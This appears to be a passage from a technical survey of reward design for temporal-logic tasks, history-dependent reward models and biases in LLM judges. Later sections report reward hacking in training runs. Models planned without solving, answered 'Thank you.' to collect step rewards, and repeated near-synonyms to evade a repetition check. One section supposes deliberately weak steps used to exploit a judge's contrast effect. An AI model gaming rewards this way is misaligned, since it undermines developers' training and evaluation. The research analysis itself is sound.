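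Under this reward, each accepting transition ends the run in a winning state with probability $1-\zeta$, where $0<\zeta<1$, and only that state gives reward. A run with $k$ accepting transitions wins with probability $1-\zeta^k$, and a run with infinitely many wins with probability 1. The frequency of accepting transitions no longer affects the score of such a run, so the reliable policy above now scores 1 and the risky one 0.5.

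A run that violates the formula can still win by luck if it takes some accepting transitions along the way. Hahn and colleagues prove that a large enough $\zeta$ makes this harmless: above some threshold, every policy that maximises the chance of winning also maximises the chance of satisfying the formula. It suffices that

$$(1-\zeta)\,f_{\max}<\delta,$$

where $f_{\max}$ is the largest expected number of accepting transitions before a run settles into its final pattern, and $\delta$ is the gap in success probability between the best policy and the next best. The learner usually knows neither number. If some policy satisfies the formula with certainty, any $\zeta$ will do in theory.

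In practice, the method can fail when $\zeta$ is too low. In one test, the agent chose between a path that had many accepting transitions but led to a dead end and a path that had none but led to lasting success. If the first path had 20 accepting transitions, for example, the chance of winning on it would be almost 100 per cent at $\zeta=0.5$, 18 per cent at 0.99 and 0.2 per cent at 0.9999. At low $\zeta$, Q-learning rated the two paths equally after 20,000 episodes, and the resulting policy satisfied the formula only half the time. At high $\zeta$, it chose the path to lasting success.

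But a high $\zeta$ also delays the reward. At 0.9999, a successful run takes an average of 10,000 accepting transitions to earn it. *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2020) acknowledges that this requires long training episodes, and brings the rewards forward with a scheme equivalent to a specially biased discount. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) also adapts both rewards and discounting to the formula. These schemes also need some parameter to be close enough to 1, and how close depends on the environment.

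### Why a discounted reward cannot do it in general

Discounting can keep an agent from putting off a task forever. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) gives an example with two states, 0 and 1, in which the agent can move to either at any step and must eventually reach 1. Without discounting, moving to 1 now and staying in 0 both have value 1, since the agent can still succeed after either. An agent that picks any action of highest value may therefore wait forever. With discounting, moving now has a higher value than waiting.

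The same impatience can also make the agent prefer a fast gamble to a slow certainty. Suppose one route takes the agent to the office immediately with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it stuck forever. The other route leads into a queue, where the agent has a 1 per cent chance of getting through at each step, so it eventually arrives with probability 1. The reward for arriving is 1. With $\gamma=0.9$, the gamble is worth 0.90 and the queue about 0.08. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.999 increases the queue's value to 0.91, which is just enough to rank the routes correctly. But if the chance per step is 0.1 per cent, the queue is worth only 0.50, and the agent prefers the gamble again.

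*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proves that even for the task "eventually reach $b$", there is an environment for which no discounted reward has the right optimal policy under all transition probabilities. This holds even if the reward depends on the whole history. The theorem applies to rewards that the designer fixes before knowing the probabilities, as is normal in reinforcement learning.

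If a task has a deadline and every run lasts exactly $H$ steps, with a reward only at the end, discounting multiplies every policy's value by the same factor, $\gamma^H$, and so does not change their ranking. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proves this, and also proves that discounting favours speed again if runs end as soon as the task succeeds. In that case, with $\gamma=0.99$, a 90 per cent chance of delivering the coffee at step 20 is worth 0.74, while certain delivery at step 60 is worth 0.55. A designer who cares only whether the task is done by the deadline should therefore withhold the reward until step $H$.

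### How many samples are enough?

Even with a correct objective, the learner may need an unlimited amount of experience. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, consider two environments that look the same until something rare happens. In each, one action leads to the goal with probability $p$ per step and the other leads to a permanent trap with probability $p$; otherwise the agent stays put. The two environments differ only in which action is which. Until the agent has left the starting state at least once, it can only guess. To have a failure probability of at most $\delta$ in both environments, it needs at least

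$$N\ge\frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

samples. For $\delta=0.1$ that is about 1,600 when $p$ is one in a thousand and 1.6 million when $p$ is one in a million. Since the learner doesn't know $p$, no fixed number is enough.

Their theorem covers all of LTL. A number of samples chosen without knowing the environment's probabilities can guarantee a near-optimal policy with high probability only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to tell whether a run satisfies the formula. "Coffee, then office" doesn't meet this condition, because an agent that has not delivered yet might still do so. Adding "within 100 steps" fixes this. In experiments with published algorithms, including those of the Sadigh, Hahn and Bozkurt groups, the number of samples needed rose steeply as $p$ fell.

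This limit applies to guarantees that must hold across all environments. If the designer knows that every relevant transition has a probability of at least one in a hundred, these two environments are not very difficult.

### Long-run average reward

One can maximise the average reward per step over an endless run instead of discounting. Alur and colleagues show that this works for "eventually reach $b$", because with a reward of 1 at every step after the first arrival, the average equals the probability of arriving. For "visit $b$ infinitely often", they prove that no reward machine that reads only the event labels works in every environment. They left open whether a machine built for the particular states and actions could do better.

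*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le et al., 2024) gives a translation to average reward for every ω-regular task. For example, an agent might have to keep returning to the second of two squares but also be allowed to rest on the first. Both squares are in a region where the agent can satisfy the task forever. If the reward machine rewarded every step in that region, the agent could stay on the first square and get full reward without ever doing the task. The machine therefore picks one fixed routine that satisfies the task, here walking back and forth, and gives a reward of 1 for each step that follows it. After a deviation, it gives no more reward.

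The resulting average reward of a policy never exceeds the probability that the policy satisfies the formula, and the best achievable values of the two are equal. The Rabin rewards lacked this property, which guarantees that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average reward is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best success probability.

The machine can need a lot of memory. The learner doesn't know in advance which transitions are possible, so the machine records every transition seen so far and revises its routines when new ones appear. On the 108-square OfficeWorld grid with two automaton states and deterministic moves, there are 864 transitions and up to $2^{864}$ sets of them to remember. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, even without knowing how likely they are, the machine needs only one state more than the automaton. Le and colleagues also prove that a learner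 can reach an optimal policy by solving discounted problems with $\gamma$ ever closer to 1, but no finite amount of training guarantees that it has reached one. The results assume finitely many states, all visible to the agent. For continuous states and actions, guarantees remain an open problem according to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026).

Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, present a more practical but less general version, which trains an agent in one unbroken run, with no resets to the start. They tried 200 random settings of each method on each task, training for 10 million steps per setting. At least some settings worked for the new method on every task, but on many tasks none worked for the earlier methods of Hahn and Bozkurt. The earlier methods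 also learned well when resets were allowed. The new method covers only tasks that no finite stretch of behaviour can violate, so it handles "visit A and B forever" but not "never C".

### Formulas and rewards together

Designers often want a requirement and a preference at once. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that patrols four rooms, with a dangling electrical wire on the path between two of them. The robot can take a detour or try to fix the wire, which has a 1 in 5 chance of disabling it. If all paths between neighbouring rooms are equally long, a round takes six legs with the detour and four without. A reward of 1 per round then averages 1/6 per leg for the robot that takes the detour and $0.8/4=1/5$ for the robot that tries the repair.

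An ω-regular reward machine is a reward machine with some transitions marked as accepting. The agent must first maximise the probability of taking accepting transitions infinitely often and then, among the policies that do so, maximise the discounted reward. When completed rounds were marked as accepting, the trained robot took the detour. The method again relies on parameters being large enough for the environment, in this case $\zeta$ and a weight on the requirement.

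There may also be no best policy. Suppose action $a$ gives a reward of 1, action $b$ gives 0, and the requirement is to take $b$ infinitely often. Any policy that meets the requirement could collect more reward by delaying the first $b$ a little longer. Hahn and colleagues suggest using their machines to fix the boat race by requiring that the boat eventually finish. A near-optimal boat would then finish, but only after circling for points until further points would add almost nothing to its return.

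## When do learned evaluators score histories rather than states?

Reward machines and temporal formulas explicitly specify which past events matter, but learned evaluators do not. The designers of a learned evaluator may not know how much of a score depends on the step being evaluated and how much on what came before it.

### Three ways the past can enter a score

Sometimes the task itself depends on order, as in the coffee and office example. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which concerns computer-use agents, contrasts runs of hundreds of steps, where the path matters, with the usual scoring on the OSWorld benchmark, which depends only on the final state. An agent that deletes a file and later restores it from a backup can end in the same state as one that never touched the file. To distinguish the two, an evaluator has to score the history.

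In other cases, an earlier part of the trajectory changes the score of a later step even though it has no bearing on that step's merit. We call this spillover. For example, a judge might overlook a wrong calculation in step nine because the first eight steps were tidy.

The evaluator's own earlier verdicts on other items can also change a score, an effect this report calls carry-over. A judge that reviews 30 unrelated answers in one conversation has 29 of its own verdicts in its context when it scores the last one.

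Spillover and carry-over are both wrong judgments, because the intended standard doesn't depend on that part of the past. An order-dependent task isn't a fault in the evaluator, but the learner is missing information if it can't see the relevant past.

### Hold the item fixed and change its past

The same test applies in all three cases. Let $S(x\mid c)$ be the score an evaluator gives to an item $x$ after the past $c$. Keep $x$ exactly the same, replace $c$ with another past $c'$, and measure

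$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[S(x\mid c)]-\mathbb{E}[S(x\mid c')].$$

The averages are over repeated calls because many judges give different answers to the same prompt. If the intended standard requires a change of $\Delta^*$, the evaluator's error is $\Delta-\Delta^*$. For spillover and carry-over, $\Delta^*$ is zero, so any change is an error. If $x$ is the step into the office, and $c$ includes a trip to the coffee machine but $c'$ does not, then $\Delta^*$ is 1, and an evaluator that gives the same score both times has an error of $-1$.

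The test needs an adjustment when the evaluator gives a single score to a whole trajectory, because changing the past then changes part of what it is scoring. One can compare two endings, $x$ and $y$, after each of two pasts that have the same length and end in the same state. If the evaluator merely adds up Markovian rewards, then

$$S(cx)-S(cy)=S(c'x)-S(c'y),$$

since the rewards earned in the past cancel on each side. In the coffee task, with $x$ for walking into the office and $y$ for standing still, the difference is 1 after a past with coffee and 0 after a past without it. The reward therefore depends on history.

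Without a matched comparison, an evaluator can appear to detect faults that are absent from its input. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, took correct runs of a simulated support desk and inserted one fault into each. Four of the fault types left the final reply unchanged. A judge with 14 billion parameters, shown only the customer's request and that reply, flagged between 34 and 76 per cent of those faulty runs. It flagged the clean runs just as often, because the text it was shown was identical. When told to check each step, the same model flagged every fault of those four types and none of 100 clean runs.

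Editing a history can also change its score even when the words stay the same. In *LALM-as-a-Judge*, Ivry and Watanabe (2026) tested models that rate the safety of spoken conversations, and replaced single turns with synthetic speech. As a control, they resynthesised turns without changing the words, and safety scores rose by 0.014 to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. A difference of that size between an original conversation and an edited one may therefore come from the synthetic voice. A test that rewrites an earlier step of an agent's log needs a similar control, such as a harmless paraphrase of that step.

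### What the standard reward model assumes about raters

In a typical comparison for training a reward model, a person watches two clips, $\sigma^0$ and $\sigma^1$, and picks the better one. The standard model gives each step a Markovian reward $r(s_t,a_t)$, adds the rewards up, and turns the difference into a probability:

$$P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^0)=\frac{\exp\sum_t r(s^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp\sum_t r(s^0_t,a^0_t)+\exp\sum_t r(s^1_t,a^1_t)}.$$

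Training adjusts $r$ until the probabilities match people's choices. Adding up predicted rewards this way is still common. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does so and notes that comparisons between whole clips do not determine a unique reward for each step.

If the ratings depend on history, a sum of this kind must assign some of the credit wrongly. Take four runs of the coffee task: coffee and then the office, office only, coffee only, and neither. A faithful rater gives them 1, 0, 0 and 0. Suppose the model can reward only visits to the two special squares and we fit it to these totals by least squares. It then assigns one third to each visit to the coffee machine or the office. Although the ratings were correct, the intended run earns two thirds under this reward, while an agent that steps on and off the machine's square three times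 earns 1.

Psychology gives another reason to doubt that a clip's rating is the sum of its per-step rewards. Suppose a viewer follows the peak-end rule and rates a clip by averaging its most intense moment and its last. One clip has four steps that the viewer would value at 2 each, and another has the same four steps followed by a step worth 1. The sums are 8 and 9, so the standard model ranks the longer clip higher, but the peak-end ratings are 2 and 1.5, so the viewer prefers the shorter one. The added step therefore has a reward of $-0.5$, though it would have a reward of $+1$ at the start of a clip. To predict these rewards, a model has to track the best moment so far and the latest one.

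Early and colleagues also mention a bias towards the steps seen most recently, which they attribute to limited memory. A rater with this bias might give different ratings to two clips that show the same events in opposite orders, even when the order doesn't matter for the task.

However, people can depart from the sum without being influenced by history at all. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites evidence from 2022 that summed rewards over short clips predict human choices poorly, and uses regret instead: how much worse the behaviour was than the best available. With deterministic moves and no discounting, the regret of a clip is

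$$V^*(s_0)-\Big(\sum_t r_t+V^*(s_T)\Big),$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the best return still achievable from state $s$. A robot that walks towards its goal for the length of a clip and a robot that walks away from it may both have earned nothing so far, but the first has less regret because it ends closer to the goal. A rater who prefers it is considering where the clip leads. This regret is itself a sum of terms that each depend on one step, so it needs no memory. (If both clips start in the same state and end in the same state, the two models make the same prediction.)

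*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) collected live feedback from 50 people and found that nearly identical stretches of behaviour, at least 100 time steps apart in the same run, often received sharply different feedback. This comes close to the fixed-item test, because the behaviour was almost the same but the history before it differed. However, the study did not control that history, so the difference could also come from fatigue, slow reactions or standards that drifted during the session.

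### Reward models with memory

In 2022, Early and colleagues dropped the assumption that a rater scores each step independently. They treated a trajectory as a bag of steps with a known total score but unknown individual scores, a setting called multiple instance learning. The simplest models of this kind ignore the order of the items in a bag, but Early and colleagues used an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the steps in order and carries a small memory vector from each to the next. The best version of their model predicts a reward for each step from that memory and the step itself, and training compares the sum of these rewards with the rater's total.

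They tried this on five tasks. In four of them, an agent moved around a flat area and observed only its own position:

- In Timer, a treasure zone cost 1 per step up to step 50 and paid 1 per step afterwards.
- In Moving, the zone drifted from side to side.
- In Key, it paid only after a visit to a key.
- In Charger, it paid more the longer the agent had first spent in a charging area.

The fifth task was a version of the Lunar Lander game in which the craft had to spend 50 steps on the landing pad and then take off and hover.

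On Key, a model without memory predicted a run's total score with a mean squared error of 7.76, compared with 0.36 to 0.49 for three LSTM models. Agents trained with the best LSTM model came closest overall to the performance of agents given the true reward and its hidden state. On Timer and Lunar Lander they did better, apparently because the model's rewards and memory were easier to learn from. Agents given the true reward but no record of the hidden state did poorly, as the theory of missing information predicts.

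These results show that a model can recover a rater's memory when the rater has one. They don't show that people rate this way, because programs supplied all the scores. The tasks were also favourable, because Early and colleagues knew beforehand that two numbers of memory were enough and gave the networks exactly two. Randomly swapping the scores of some runs in the four navigation tasks did only moderate damage. On nearly every measure, the best model stayed better than the memoryless one with clean labels until at least 30 per cent of its own labels were swapped. On Key, the learned memory separated runs with the key from runs without it, but also separated runs by where the agent had started, which doesn't affect the reward. Spillover requires irrelevant history of this kind, although its presence in the memory doesn't mean that it affected the scores.

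Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, collected comparisons from people, though the people were the researchers themselves. Their model replaces the plain sum in the standard formula with

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} w_t(\sigma)\,\hat r_t(\sigma_{1:t}).$$

The reward $\hat r_t$ for step $t$ may depend on everything in the clip up to that step. The weight $w_t$ may depend on the whole clip, including later steps, and in the implemented network the weights add up to 1. A rater who follows the peak-end rule exactly would give the most intense step and the last step a weight of one half each, and all other steps a weight of zero.

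They labelled between 100 and 1,000 pairs of clips per task and trained agents on fixed datasets of recorded behaviour. The tasks were steering a four-legged robot through mazes, making simulated bodies hop or walk, and picking up objects with a robot arm. The table gives average scores, as a percentage of an expert's score for the maze and movement tasks and as success rates for the robot-arm tasks.

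| Reward used in training | Mazes | Hopping and walking | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own reward | 58.8 | 84.4 | 78.6 |
| Learned, without memory | 20.2 | 62.4 | 72.8 |
| Learned, LSTM with equal weights | 24.3 | 71.0 | 68.7 |
| Preference Transformer | 49.4 | 83.7 | 74.7 |

The LSTM could also use history, but it barely beat the memoryless model in the mazes and did worse than it with the robot arm, so access to history alone doesn't explain the result. The Preference Transformer also did well when a program made the comparisons by adding up Markovian rewards, so at least part of its advantage doesn't come from history-dependent raters. The researchers' own choices often differed from the program's, and they give the example of a person noticing which way the robot was heading. Regret could explain that example as easily as memory could.

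The clearest case for scoring histories was a simulated hopper that learned a new trick, a double backflip in each jump, from 300 comparisons. It failed to learn the trick with a memoryless reward. The number of rotations so far is part of the task, so the task depends on order.

During policy training, Kim and colleagues used only $\hat r_t$ as the reward and dropped the weights. The learner therefore maximised an ordinary sum of the $\hat r_t$, although the researchers had fitted the model to people's choices using a weighted sum. Dropping the weights removes some bias if they reflect something like the peak-end rule, but loses information if they reflect what the rater rightly cares about, such as a fall at a critical moment. The policies in the main experiments also saw only the current state.

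Later work has put history dependence into other kinds of feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) treats a person's rating as one of several grades for the entire trajectory, and notes that the best policy may then need to remember the past. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) considers the moment when a person steps in to correct a robot. One of its hypotheses is that the perceived quality of the behaviour falls steadily until the person intervenes. The other, inspired by the peak-end rule, is that quality rises to a peak and then drops, and the method estimates where the peak was. The two hypotheses therefore give opposite labels to the steps before the peak.

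### Judges that read trajectories and prefixes

A language-model judge doesn't need a special memory because its prompt contains as much of the past as its designers choose to include. The judge in *OSWorld-Pro* reads an entire trajectory in one request, then decides which subgoals the agent was pursuing at each step and whether it made progress. It can therefore use later steps to judge earlier ones. The judge in *Counsel* (2026) scores one step at a time. It reads the agent's output and a prefix containing what the agent had seen up to that point, but no later steps and none of its own verdicts on earlier ones. This rules out carry-over from those verdicts, but spillover is still possible because the prefix includes the agent's earlier mistakes and anything that made a good impression.

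*PAIR* (Kim, In and colleagues, 2026) ran the fixed-item test on prefixes. It used probes rather than prompted judges as evaluators. These simple classifiers read the internal activity of the agent's own model, Qwen2.5-7B, and predict whether a step is correct. *PAIR* took runs from two collections of tool-use tasks, GTA and ToolBench, and kept the last step of each run unchanged. Another model then rewrote one earlier step to include a plausible error: a bad inference, a misused tool, a misread result or out-of-date information.

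Some probes use the model's hidden states, the vectors in which it represents the text. These probes became much worse at separating correct last steps from incorrect ones when the prefix contained an error. Other probes use only attention statistics, such as how much of the model's attention went to earlier text. Their performance fell less when the prefix contained an error, but they did worse than the hidden-state probes when the prefix was correct.

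A second experiment separated consistency from correctness by comparing wrong steps that continued smoothly from an earlier error with correct repairs that contradicted the corrupted prefix. All three hidden-state probes performed at or below chance at ranking the repairs above the errors. Used as a reward, such a probe would tend to teach an agent to persist with its mistakes. An attention probe ranked the repairs higher.

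The paper describes the second experiment's construction in two ways, and how much the experiment shows depends on which is correct. In the main text, both the wrong steps and the repairs follow corrupted prefixes. In the appendix, only the repairs do, and the wrong steps follow clean prefixes. If the appendix is correct, an attention probe could tell the two apart just by detecting an earlier error in the prefix. The first experiment doesn't have this problem.

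The damage was also greater when the error was further back. On ToolBench, hidden-state probes were right about 85 to 90 per cent of the time when the error was in the step just before the one under review, and 60 to 68 per cent when it was seven steps back. Kim and colleagues suggest that the false account becomes more fixed in the model as correct steps follow the error. But they used runs of at most eight steps and always scored the last one, so an error seven steps back can occur only in the longest runs, which may be harder to judge wherever the error is.

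Their remedy, PAIR, feeds the hidden-state score and the attention statistics into a second classifier that has seen both clean and corrupted prefixes. On ToolBench, it ranked a correct step above an incorrect one 81 per cent of the time, against 77 per cent for a probe on the last hidden state. They then trained agents with different step scores, and compared them with agents rewarded only for the final outcome:

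| Reward | GTA success | ToolBench success |
|---|---|---|
| Final outcome only | 18.5% | 38.8% |
| Probe on the last hidden state | 13.7% | 38.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini judging each step | 23.9% | 42.0% |
| PAIR | 24.9% | 45.0% |

The one-point gap between PAIR and the step judge on GTA is little evidence that either is better, since each method had three training runs and the standard deviations were about four to six points. Success rates also don't show whether an agent has learned to game its step scores.

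Prompted judges may not share the probes' weakness, since they can reason about a prefix before scoring it. When Mohammadi told a judge to check each step, it caught all four types of silent fault. However, those runs came from a scripted support desk, and detecting an inserted fault is easier than recognising a good repair.

### Length and position

To test whether judges score longer trajectories higher, *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) proposes appending redundant repeated steps to a good trajectory and counting how often a judge prefers the padded version. It reports results only for the equivalent test on written answers, with one small judge, a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B. The judge chose the padded answer in 3 of 40 English comparisons and 10 of 40 Hindi ones.

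The same experiment shows that a judge's average preference for the first position can hide most of the effect of position. The judge saw each pair of answers in both orders. In English, it chose the better answer only 7 percentage points more often when that answer came first. Yet it gave the same verdict in both orders for only 63 per cent of pairs, and for 48 per cent in Swahili. Many verdicts changed with the order, but the changes went both ways and mostly cancelled out in the average. These percentages are rough because the experiment used only ten reference answers per language.

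To study position within a conversation, Ivry and Watanabe took 100 safe spoken dialogues of three to ten turns and created variants with one unsafe turn each. They did this for every turn, using eight kinds of unsafe content at five levels of severity, which gave 24,000 variants. Position bias is the difference between how well a judge detects the unsafe turn at a later position and in the first turn. The unsafe content also varies somewhat with position, because a language model wrote each unsafe turn to suit its place in the dialogue. An insult in an opening greeting may be more or less blatant than one in the middle of an argument.

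A judge with good overall accuracy can still err more often on some trajectories than on others. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared six judging methods on 931 trajectories from agents that operate phone apps, and its best judge agreed with human experts up to 90.9 per cent of the time. That figure is an average over all the trajectories. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 10 per cent of failed short runs and 30 per cent of failed long ones. It will wrongly pass 14 per cent of an agent's failed runs if four in five of them are short, and 26 per cent if four in five are long.

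*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) points out that error rates measured on one agent need not hold for another. The same applies during training, which in effect turns the learner into a different agent. If the judge passes long failures more often than short ones, training will favour long failures, and the judge's error rate will rise although the judge hasn't changed. It is not yet known how strongly trajectory length affects live language-model judges, and a preregistered test of this is the paper's next step.

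### When earlier verdicts affect later ones

A May 2026 experiment tested carry-over more thoroughly and named it the accumulated message effect on LLM judgments, or AMEL. Twelve models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and open-weight developers gave yes-or-no verdicts on 63 items, judging whether code was ready for use, a comment was acceptable or a meal was healthy. Each model judged the same items in a fresh conversation and after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier verdicts on other items, which were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly mixed. With ten repetitions of each combination, this came to 84,088 calls.

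The average bias score was −0.054, or about five percentage points. Ten of the twelve models showed a significant effect. In standardised terms the average is small, about 0.17 standard deviations, but in 15.3 per cent of the combinations of model, item and history, the majority verdict differed from the one in a fresh conversation. (Some of these reversals would occur by chance, since the models didn't always repeat their own answers.)

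The model's answers shifted more on items it had answered inconsistently in fresh conversations, with a standardised shift of 0.36, against 0.15 for items it had always answered the same way. In percentage points the gap was wider, about 13.5 against 4. A judge is therefore least reliable in the borderline cases where a developer most needs it.

Five earlier verdicts had about as much influence as 50, and fewer than five weren't tested. One exception was Llama 3.2 3B, whose probability of answering "yes" to questions about code moved further between 5 and 50 turns. In a follow-up with two small models, five one-sided verdicts had the same effect whether they were at the start, at the end or scattered through a 50-turn conversation. Replacing the earlier verdicts with 50 trivia questions made the effect much smaller in both models, so most of it comes from the verdicts rather than the length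 of the conversation.

The direction of the effect is less certain than its existence. The experiment's published conclusion is that models drift towards whichever answer has dominated the conversation, and that negative histories have the stronger influence. But the average bias score after histories of mostly "no" was −0.113. In the published examples, this score is the probability of "no" with the history minus the probability of "no" without it, so by that formula "no" became about 11 points less likely. In the examples, GPT-4.1 Nano rejected a comment ten times out of ten in a fresh conversation and approved it ten times out of ten after a negative history. On the code questions, both small models also became more likely to answer "yes" after every one-sided history, positive or negative. These data therefore don't establish that judges conform to their earlier verdicts. The five-point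 average is also hard to interpret as a shift in one direction, because it combines changes in the probability of "yes" with changes in the probability of "no".

The size of the effect is also uncertain because about 7 per cent of the responses contained no clear yes or no, most of them from Qwen3 30B and Claude Opus 4.6. The standardised average is 0.17, but it would be 0.025 if all of these responses had gone against the effect and 0.32 if all had gone with it. Both extremes are unlikely.

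*Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) found a contrast effect in three models that each judged the same 30 research proposals 200 times. Each time, the model judged all 30 in one conversation, in a new random order. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0 per cent of the proposals that came right after a rejection and 66.6 per cent of those that came right after an acceptance. The other two models showed a similar pattern.

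Part of that 6.4-point gap may arise because each batch contains every proposal once, so the proposals remaining after a rejection are on average slightly better. If the judge's verdict on each proposal never varied, this alone would produce a gap of $1/29$, or 3.4 points. The 95 per cent interval for the measured gap runs from 3.9 to 8.9 points, so this effect probably doesn't explain all of it. Comparing verdicts on the same proposal after a rejection and after an acceptance would show whether a gap remains once this effect is removed.

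Some developers use the influence of earlier examples on purpose. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) puts one already scored example into the prompt to steady the judge's scale, and uses the same example for all four candidate answers to a question. Any shift it causes therefore affects all four candidates, though perhaps not equally.

Carry-over can also come from an earlier score for the same piece of work. When an agent revises an answer and resubmits it, the record may include the previous draft's score. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tests this by attaching a random low score, described as an earlier evaluation, to an unchanged answer. The random score carries no information about quality, so an independent judge should give the same average with or without it. The note giving this score also labels the answer as a revision and states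 the attempt number, so a separate condition with only the revision label helps separate their effects.

The simplest way to prevent carry-over between items is to judge each one in a fresh context. This takes more compute, because the judge must reread its instructions for each item. Mixing good and bad items in a shared conversation works less well. In the AMEL experiment, mixing kept verdicts from drifting as the conversation went on, but even when the mix was even, verdicts still differed from those in a fresh conversation.

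A learner can exploit carry-over only if its items share a judge's context, and even that may not be enough. Suppose a judge reads a batch of answers in random order and training credits each answer with only its own score. An answer then gets no credit for making the next one look better, so the effect is noise to the learner. If a judge instead scores the steps of one trajectory in turn, in one conversation with its earlier verdicts in view, the learner's return includes all the later scores, and an early step gets credit for its influence on them. With a contrast effect, a deliberately weak step could in principle raise the scores of the steps after it. But at the size measured for Gemini, the learner would lose one acceptance on the rejected step and gain only 0.064 of an acceptance on the next, so it would come out ahead only if the effect persisted at full strength for at least 16 steps.

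## How do learners exploit step scores and rewards for improvement?

In several training experiments, learners gained reward by changing how many steps they wrote, what they put after their answer, or how good their first attempt was. Most of these experiments used mathematics or programming problems, where a known answer or a set of tests gives the true return. Writing a deliberately weak step to make the next one look better is still hypothetical.

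### Planning without solving

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, usually with the problem and the earlier steps as input. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained one on a dataset of mathematical solutions in which people had marked each step as right or wrong. They then used its scores as the reward for a language model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

Reinforcement learning normally credits a step with its own reward plus all later ones. Their method, PURE, instead credits it with the lowest score from that step onwards. If $r_1,\dots,r_n$ are the step scores and $w$ is the worst step, the two kinds of credit (with no discounting) are

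$$G_t^{\text{sum}}=\sum_{i=t}^{n} r_i,\qquad G_t^{\min}=\begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n)&\text{if }t\le w,\\0&\text{if }t>w.\end{cases}$$

Suppose a response has two sensible planning steps and then a wrong calculation:

| Step | Score | Credit, sum form | Credit, minimum form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plan | 0.9 | 1.1 | −0.6 |
| 2. Plan | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 3. Wrong calculation | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

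If we ignore the baseline that training usually subtracts, steps with positive credit become more likely and steps with negative credit become less likely. Under the sum form, the model therefore learns to plan more and calculate less. Stopping after the two planning steps gives a total reward of 1.7, and a third planning step with a score of 0.8 would raise it to 2.5. Under the minimum form, the whole response becomes less likely, as it should when the answer is wrong, and extra planning doesn't increase the reward.

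Cheng and colleagues show the same pattern in a real response with three planning steps and six solution steps. The sum form gave the planning steps credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82. All six solution steps got negative credit, including some that the reward model had scored well, because later mistakes outweighed their own scores.

With the sum form, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen to about 30 per cent, from 39.5 per cent before training. In one example of this failure, the model answered a trigonometry problem with seven steps, each under its own heading, that advised which identities to use but calculated nothing.

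With the minimum form, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps. Step scores alone brought the model to an average of 48.3 per cent, the same as a model rewarded for matching the known answer to every problem. (The paper reports 49.3, but the five scores in its results average 48.3.) On one benchmark, training with step scores took about 30 per cent as many training steps to reach the same accuracy. These figures come from the best version of the model saved during training, so they leave out what happened afterwards.

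At training step 270, the score from the reward model was rising while the number of correct answers fell sharply. The model being trained had started to answer problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. Every run that relied on step scores alone eventually had this problem. Cheng and colleagues attribute it to the reward model scoring each step from only the text so far, so the score can't reflect that no solution will follow.

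The minimum form also contributes to this failure in the example above. Stopping after the two planning steps raises the minimum from −0.6 to 0.8. Even a correct calculation that scores 0.7 would lower the minimum to 0.7, although it would raise the sum from 1.7 to 2.4. An extra step can never raise the minimum, so the minimum form rewards neither padding nor finishing the solution.

Their remedy was to add a reward for correct final answers on about 800 of the 8,000 training problems. This kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3 per cent. Nearly all of that gain came from one benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60 to 82.5 per cent. The average on the other four rose only from about 45 to 46 per cent. The stable training is therefore better evidence for the remedy than the higher average. The same reward had not prevented the collapse at step 25 under the sum form.

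The mixture also failed in one run where Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores and trained a different model, Qwen2.5-7B. At step 361, long and highly repetitive responses began to pass the answer check, and training collapsed within five steps. Withholding the reward when a program detected repetition helped little, because the model learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms that the program missed.

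In all these runs, the model's input at each step was the problem and everything it had written so far, so no history was missing. The reward model had less information because it scored each step without access to later steps.

### Careful steps, unfinished work

Step scores can also interfere with finishing a task when training doesn't add them up. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (Zhao, Cao and Hu, October 2026) describes an agent, based on Qwen3.5-9B, that edits film trailers. It had four kinds of task: choosing shots, ordering them, trimming them, and finishing the sound and transitions. The last, called Fine Cut, took the untrained agent 87 turns on average, compared with 15 to 22 for the others.

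Every run received an outcome score for the finished edit. In some versions of the training, a judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, also scored each turn after reading the interaction so far and the result of the agent's action. The credit for turn $t$ of run $i$ was

$$A_{i,t}=A_i^{\text{out}}+\lambda\,\frac{r_{i,t}-\mu_t}{\sigma_t},$$

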